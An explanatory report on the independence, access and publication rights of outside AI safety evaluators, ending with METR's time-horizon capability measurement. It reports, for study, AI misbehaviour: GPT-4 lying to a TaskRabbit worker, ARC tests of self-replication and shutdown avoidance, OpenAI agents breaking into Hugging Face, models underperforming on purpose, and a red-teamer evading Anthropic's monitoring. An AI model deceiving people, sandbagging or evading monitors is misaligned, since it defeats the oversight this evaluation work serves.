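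Government contracts give an evaluator income that doesn't come from AI developers, but they make the government a client. METR earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most general AI models. A government doesn't sell models, but if it is counting on its AI industry for growth, it may not welcome bad news about that industry.

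Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled levy. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, so a company that spent $40 billion would owe $20 million. They estimate that each company would likely pay $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would no longer have to please a developer to get their next job. Developers would still control access, though, and companies could lobby the nonprofit.

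Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when they underestimate a danger. Koivula and Tlaie cite the example of Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now certifies cars and medical devices. An AI insurer could likewise offer lower premiums to companies that pass a credible assessment.

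That arrangement works only if the law makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause and the losses are small enough for an insurer to survive. Losses from a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice might be small enough. A pandemic would produce claims far beyond any insurer's means, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for better testing for that risk. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, because until then nobody knows what is covered.

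### Enron and the rating agencies

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud.

In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But the company still pays for its own audit, and a client that can choose its assessor can also get the answer it wants by picking a lenient one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant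 competitor. The agencies' government certification did not prevent this.

Scholl criticises a plan for "independent verification organisations", which governments would license to check AI developers against safety standards. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the plan, told CNBC that government oversight is needed because evaluators who rely on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Scholl sees the same risk, but they disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence is enough to counter it. Scholl thinks penalties come too late and are too small, and notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

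Scholl's argument is stronger, at least while developers can choose among licensed verifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to audit the auditors. Both would help, but a fund that picks the assessor would remove the cause of the problem, which is that developers choose their own.

### Accenture and the September 2026 letter

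Under an arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty to evaluate it from the inside. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, as Andersen did with Enron. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and NPR describes the group's aim as getting more businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools. A damning evaluation could make those tools harder to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

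Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Those sums are not Accenture's fee. Even a fee of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract. Anthropic cites urgency as its reason for paying Accenture directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

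The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter appeared the same day as the Accenture announcement, 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives its minimum conditions for calling an embedded evaluator independent:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
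- The evaluator accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The letter allows ordinary fees, so Anthropic's payments do not in themselves break it. The joint business group appears to break the second condition.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, sets a different test. It asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to pass the dependence part easily. METR, which needs Anthropic's models and free tokens to do its work, is arguably more dependent, but it has no product to sell alongside Anthropic. The letter's conditions are the better guide because they cover the kind of second business that compromised Andersen.

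The conditions cover organisations but not the individuals who do the work. AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard, does cover individuals, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found large gaps in it. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. The truthful answer is no for someone who left that company last month or is about to join it. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No".

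Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in it the year before, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

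### METR's ties to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable candidate. Critics soon objected that METR was too close to Anthropic. One of them, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

The claim about investors spread mainly through a post on X by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly 5 million views. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares that help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving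 says that organisation did not receive them.

METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so the chain is unproven. METR could largely settle the question by publishing every large donation and the donor's holdings in AI companies. AEF-1 does not require this disclosure.

The personal ties are better documented, mostly by METR itself. Some of its staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) compares these relationships with the rules for accountants,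 who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. These restrictions do not cover outside investors. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It told NPR that the policy balances "required skills and potential bias", so someone with a conflict may stay on a team if nobody else can do the job.

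METR's published work gives some reason to trust it. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring "with modest effort". An evaluator trying to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. METR may still have softened its wording elsewhere, and outsiders have no way to detect this.

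Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last objection seems the most serious, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director on Apollo's board, made the same complaint about the whole field to NPR, saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change that.

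### Too few people

Most people who know how to assess frontier AI work for the companies that build it (Fortune, 2026). Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their career.

Money is no longer the tightest limit, at least for METR. It has $71 million in commitments and fewer than 50 employees, or more than $1.4 million per employee, though a good part of that may go on computing. METR says it has hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and moved some of its contractors into full-time jobs. But training people takes time, and a nonprofit cannot match a developer's offer of shares.

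Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave a developer usually cannot sell their shares straight away, so someone who becomes an evaluator may still profit when their old employer does well. Tom Cunningham, for instance, left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the OpenAI job in the report's AEF-1 checklist, but does not say whether Cunningham kept any shares.

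Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving either way between developers and auditors. The field is so small that a long period would exclude many of the best candidates and weaken the tests. Disclosure would be much less disruptive. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could adopt the same rule now without losing anyone. They would also lose little by asking a person in job talks to sit out one assessment. The shortage of candidates justifies hiring former employees of developers, but it doesn't justify concealing their ties.

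The shortage also affects how assessments are done. METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was done by a team of three who spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia or subcontract to one another, so that no single team needs every kind of expert. They also propose accreditation by specialty, which would help buyers tell what each organisation can do.

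### Questions to ask about independence

A buyer can put these questions to an assessor before signing, and a reader can look for the answers in the finished report.

- **Who chose the assessor, and who approved the individuals on the team?** Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its assessors' teams.
- **What did the developer provide, and how much does the assessor rely on it?** Free model use counts as well as money. A fee that makes up 2% of an assessor's income is a much smaller worry than one that makes up 60%.
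- **Does the assessor, or its parent company, do any other business with the developer?** Ask how much that business is worth compared with the evaluation.
- **Do the assessor's owners or largest donors hold shares in the developer or a rival?** A stake in a rival could tempt an assessor to be too harsh.
- **Has anyone on the team worked for the developer in the past four years, or discussed a job there?** Ask about shares and close relationships too.
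- **What did the assessor do about each conflict it found?** Removing someone from the team is a stronger remedy than a line in an appendix.
- **Has the assessor ever published something that a client disliked?** A long record of favourable reports might only mean that the clients were careful, but one awkward finding in print is hard to fake.

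## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

Even an assessor with no ties to a developer can judge only what the developer lets it see. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on what the assessor may look at, how long it has and what it may publish. A reader who knows these terms can work out which conclusions the assessor could reach.

### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels of depth. With black-box access, an assessor sends the model prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access also lets the assessor see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, the assessor can read and change all of the model's internal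 signals. Training data, documents and conversations with staff fall outside these levels because they concern how the developer built and tested the model.

| Access | The assessor can find out | The assessor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether the model gives useful help with a laboratory step when someone asks in certain ways | Whether a prompt that nobody tried would draw out more |
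| Grey-box | How much more harmful help the model gives after an attacker retrains it | Whether changing the model's internal signals would expose a hidden ability |
| White-box | Whether changing those signals exposes an ability that ordinary prompts miss | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions |
| Training data | Whether dangerous biology papers got past the developer's filters | Whether the model has a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour |
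| Documents | Whether the developer's own tests agree with what it published | What nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Which tests the team dropped for lack of time | Whether the staff remember correctly and are telling the whole story |

The main weakness of black-box access is that the assessor sees only the answers its prompts produce. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the assessor would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, an assessor that knows which answer to check can calculate its probability directly. A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.4 each has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

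Black-box access can include more than the name suggests. Charnock and colleagues count access to "checkpoints" (versions saved partway through training), versions that refuse nothing, and the model's "chain of thought" (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). OpenAI gave some assessors of GPT-5 these things in 2025, and says that reading the chain of thought helped them find cases where the model underperformed on purpose. METR's predecessor, ARC, had asked for more than this two years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's view that nobody could reliably judge the risky abilities of GPT-4 at launch until ARC had tested the final version and done its own further training.

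Information about a model can also be thin or full. Charnock and colleagues combine it with depth of access to make three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, such as a list of topics the developer kept out of the training data. It might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, such as figures for how well the safety filters work. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
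- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, including full reports of the developer's own tests. It might suit a release decision that depends on the assessor's result.

The European code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, and Charnock and colleagues propose the three levels as a way to do so. A contract that cites AL2 would be clearer than one that promises "deep access". But the levels leave out access to staff, which is not among the taxonomy's four types of information (training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safety measures). When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it relied on interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers.

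More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor who has all the training data may still fail to find a hidden trigger by prompting, though white-box access would make the search much easier.

### How short tests weaken results

According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors given three weeks or less can find obvious problems and roughly gauge a model's abilities, but they usually lack time to design new tests, build suitable tools or repeat failed runs. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

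METR complained the same year that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than it had for the earlier o1, and it expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of developers' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. METR therefore seems to have lacked time more than versions to test.

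A rushed capability evaluation usually underestimates a model, because testers who run out of time miss abilities more often than they report ones that don't exist. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 40% in a one-week test, but the testers would have got it to 55% with three more weeks and better tools. The developer could honestly publish the 40% figure and still release the model without the safeguards it needed. A score from a short test is therefore best read as a minimum.

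Besides causing delay, longer tests give the developer more time to change the model, so the version assessors spent a month on may differ from the one it releases.

Since 2025 some assessors have gained time by working outside the release schedule. METR plans to periodically repeat the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, regardless of what developers are launching, though participants approve which non-public information it discloses. OpenAI's newest arrangements last weeks or months. These longer studies help with dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally, but they may do little for a release decision due next week. METR acknowledged in 2025 that testing before release was not enough on its own to manage the risk.

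### The contract terms that OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It called them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include what the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. A tester bound by such a contract would therefore need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

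Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication on two further conditions. They must not reveal confidential information without permission, and OpenAI must first review and approve the text in writing. Answers from unreleased models count as confidential, and so does any work a tester produces with those models. A model counts as unreleased if that version is not public on the proposed date of publication. The duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret.

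Suppose a tester finds in March that an unreleased version of an OpenAI model gives detailed help with growing a pathogen. OpenAI trains the behaviour away and releases a safer version in April. The tester's results on the April version are no longer confidential, but the March result still is. The public may learn that the product refuses such requests without learning that it needed a late repair. That omission would be serious because a hurried repair may not hold up against a determined attacker.

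OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. It points to work it has approved, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1. However, the published approval clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. A fairer clause would list the grounds and set a deadline, after which the tester could publish.

A deadline could still leave time for repairs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI issued seven principles for its assessors in September 2026, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers have long given companies such a period, because publishing a flaw invites attackers to exploit it.

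### Why developers fear leaks

Assessors need some of the information that developers most want to keep from rivals. A developer's training methods, for instance, bear on how its next model might misbehave and are among its most valuable secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic says it shows evidence to evaluators rather than to everyone because some of the material could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

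The fear of leaks is greater when one assessor serves several developers, as METR now does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but warn that people who review several companies could pass on know-how unintentionally. Some of that exchange would be welcome. If METR saw a good way to monitor agents at one company, the public would want METR to ask the other company why it had nothing similar. Passing on a clever training method would not be welcome, and an assessor may not always notice when a question reveals one.

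Attackers also target assessors. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Other industries have dealt with similar worries through accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and rules that give visitors only the access their job requires. OpenAI used strict controls of this kind between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined its system for monitoring AI agents. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

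OpenAI received a 61-page report from that exercise, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, although they expected more openness in future. The physical controls make such tight limits on publication harder to justify. A secret would be more likely to leak through someone's memory or a stolen laptop than through a public report that OpenAI had already checked.

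### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic began to sort its outside evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Material for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | Nobody named at the launch | More information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic may require redactions, which they may challenge in public |
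| Third | Six METR employees | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Much the same as the second tier |

METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and office space. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's findings and can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

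METR's team also has no access to those three categories during the work. Excluding customer data and lawyers' advice seems reasonable. Excluding architecture could matter more, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make misbehaviour harder to spot. METR might see the effects in its tests without learning the cause.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some details could help an attacker, so Anthropic has a good reason to read the review before publication. Narrow redactions would deal with this danger as well as a veto does, and would still let SecureBio publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic's work with Accenture is also at an early stage, and Accenture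 has more limited rights than METR.

Negotiation improved the terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

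### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** has sent a team of six for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
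- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.) METR sets its own priorities within that run. It has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It plans a longer study in early 2027.
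- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, to help find and correct unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire appears to have the deepest access to OpenAI's models, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but the other three firms are better sources for an independent verdict on OpenAI.

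Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so the public cannot see results on models that no outsider can test later. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may also hear disputes.

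Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has similar terms. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions, which may remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

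The rules on staff interviews are stricter. Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

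Requiring confirmation has some merit, since one employee's remark is weak evidence and may be mistaken. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee who is not on it could not raise a serious worry about a manager in confidence. If such an employee contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

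In exchange, the assessors have won the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers can tell whether a search found nothing or was not allowed.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

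Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

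Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first task is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that METR said in that proposal that an outside team would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

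OpenAI has a better case under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies agreed to independent assessments. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met that commitment, and welcomes the four projects as a start, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

In early December one of the assessors, Apollo Research, became involved in the disagreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing talks. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa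 por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither Meinke nor Chen has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

Both men could be describing the same facts. Apollo's work has two stages, and Chen describes only the access OpenAI initially planned to give. But evidence from part of one training run could not settle three of Apollo's four claims, least of all the claim about internal use. If OpenAI grants no further access, Apollo will have to leave those three claims unresolved. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

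### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

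The researchers describe OpenAI as backing away from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that, in the week Balesni left OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

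The two accounts could both be true, since the three may have broken a confidentiality rule at a company that was also narrowing its commitments. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the firings were justified. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of letting companies oversee themselves.

Three employees have lost their jobs over contact with outside assessors. Whether or not that was justified, some of their remaining colleagues will probably say less in interviews as a result. An assessor can reduce that risk by agreeing a contract, before the work begins, that sets out what employees may share and promises that nobody will be penalised for following those rules.

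## Measuring what a model can do

Capability evaluations follow much the same steps whatever the danger. The evaluators write a threat model, build tasks that represent its steps, and measure how well people do those tasks. They then get the best performance they can from the AI model and score it. Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised to act differently. A poor choice at any step can change the conclusion.

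### ARC Evals and GPT-4

The best-known early evaluation is the 2023 test in which ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, examined whether GPT-4 could keep itself running on the internet and spread without human help. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, ARC's staff placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and pass jobs to copies of itself. They investigated whether that program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested the model on smaller tasks it would need to do along the way, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for odd jobs.

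In one of those jobs, which became famous, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC's staff had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

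Many retellings leave out that ARC's staff suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could tell a useful lie when a task called for one, but it does little to show that the model could have arranged the hire alone.

ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC had tested early versions, without training them further on the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the failures, such as the ability to handle longer texts. The test could therefore show only that those early versions failed with that simple program. It also provided no scale for comparing them with the next model.

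### How METR built a scale

Ordinary tests of AI, called benchmarks, don't measure progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores on the harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got round this in 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks and placed them all on one scale by how long each takes a skilled human. The tasks range from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems designed to take an expert eight hours.

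A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR worries that a model could escape human control or speed up AI research, and these skills matter for both threats.

METR finds the human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human attempts, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

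The next step is elicitation, in which METR's staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They also fix failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a command sent in the wrong format. They then score the model on a separate set of tasks, so they can't tune the scaffold to the tasks that determine the score.

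The choice of scaffold can affect a model's score considerably. When METR moved to different testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new. The score for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Some of that is chance, but o3 and GPT-4o both scored significantly better with the old software.

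METR then runs each task six times. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but breakdowns and checks usually extend this to at least a week or two. Reviewers also look for cheating and for runs that ended only because the model used up its token budget.

### The formula

A model rarely succeeds on every task below some length and fails on every longer one. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

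p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's horizon. The slope b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of t changes the bracket by the same amount. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

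A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted chance of about 23% of completing an eight-hour task. The task is 480 minutes long, two doublings above the horizon, so the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × 2)).

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

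Users who want more reliability can calculate the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon of 120 minutes and the slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives 2.31, the number of times the task length must be halved. Halving 120 minutes 2.31 times leaves about 24 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ widely in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

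METR says a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, so it isn't 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of job every day might therefore see it succeed nearly always or hardly ever.

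### What the measurements show

The original study used 170 tasks and 13 models released from 2019 onwards. GPT-2, the oldest, completed nothing that took a person more than a minute, while the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR projected from this trend that a model would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

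METR (2026) revised the suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or were easy to cheat on. The revision barely changed the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019, but it reduced the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the scores of older models and raised those of recent ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

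| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
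| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures in every row but the last are from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which was published after the correction.

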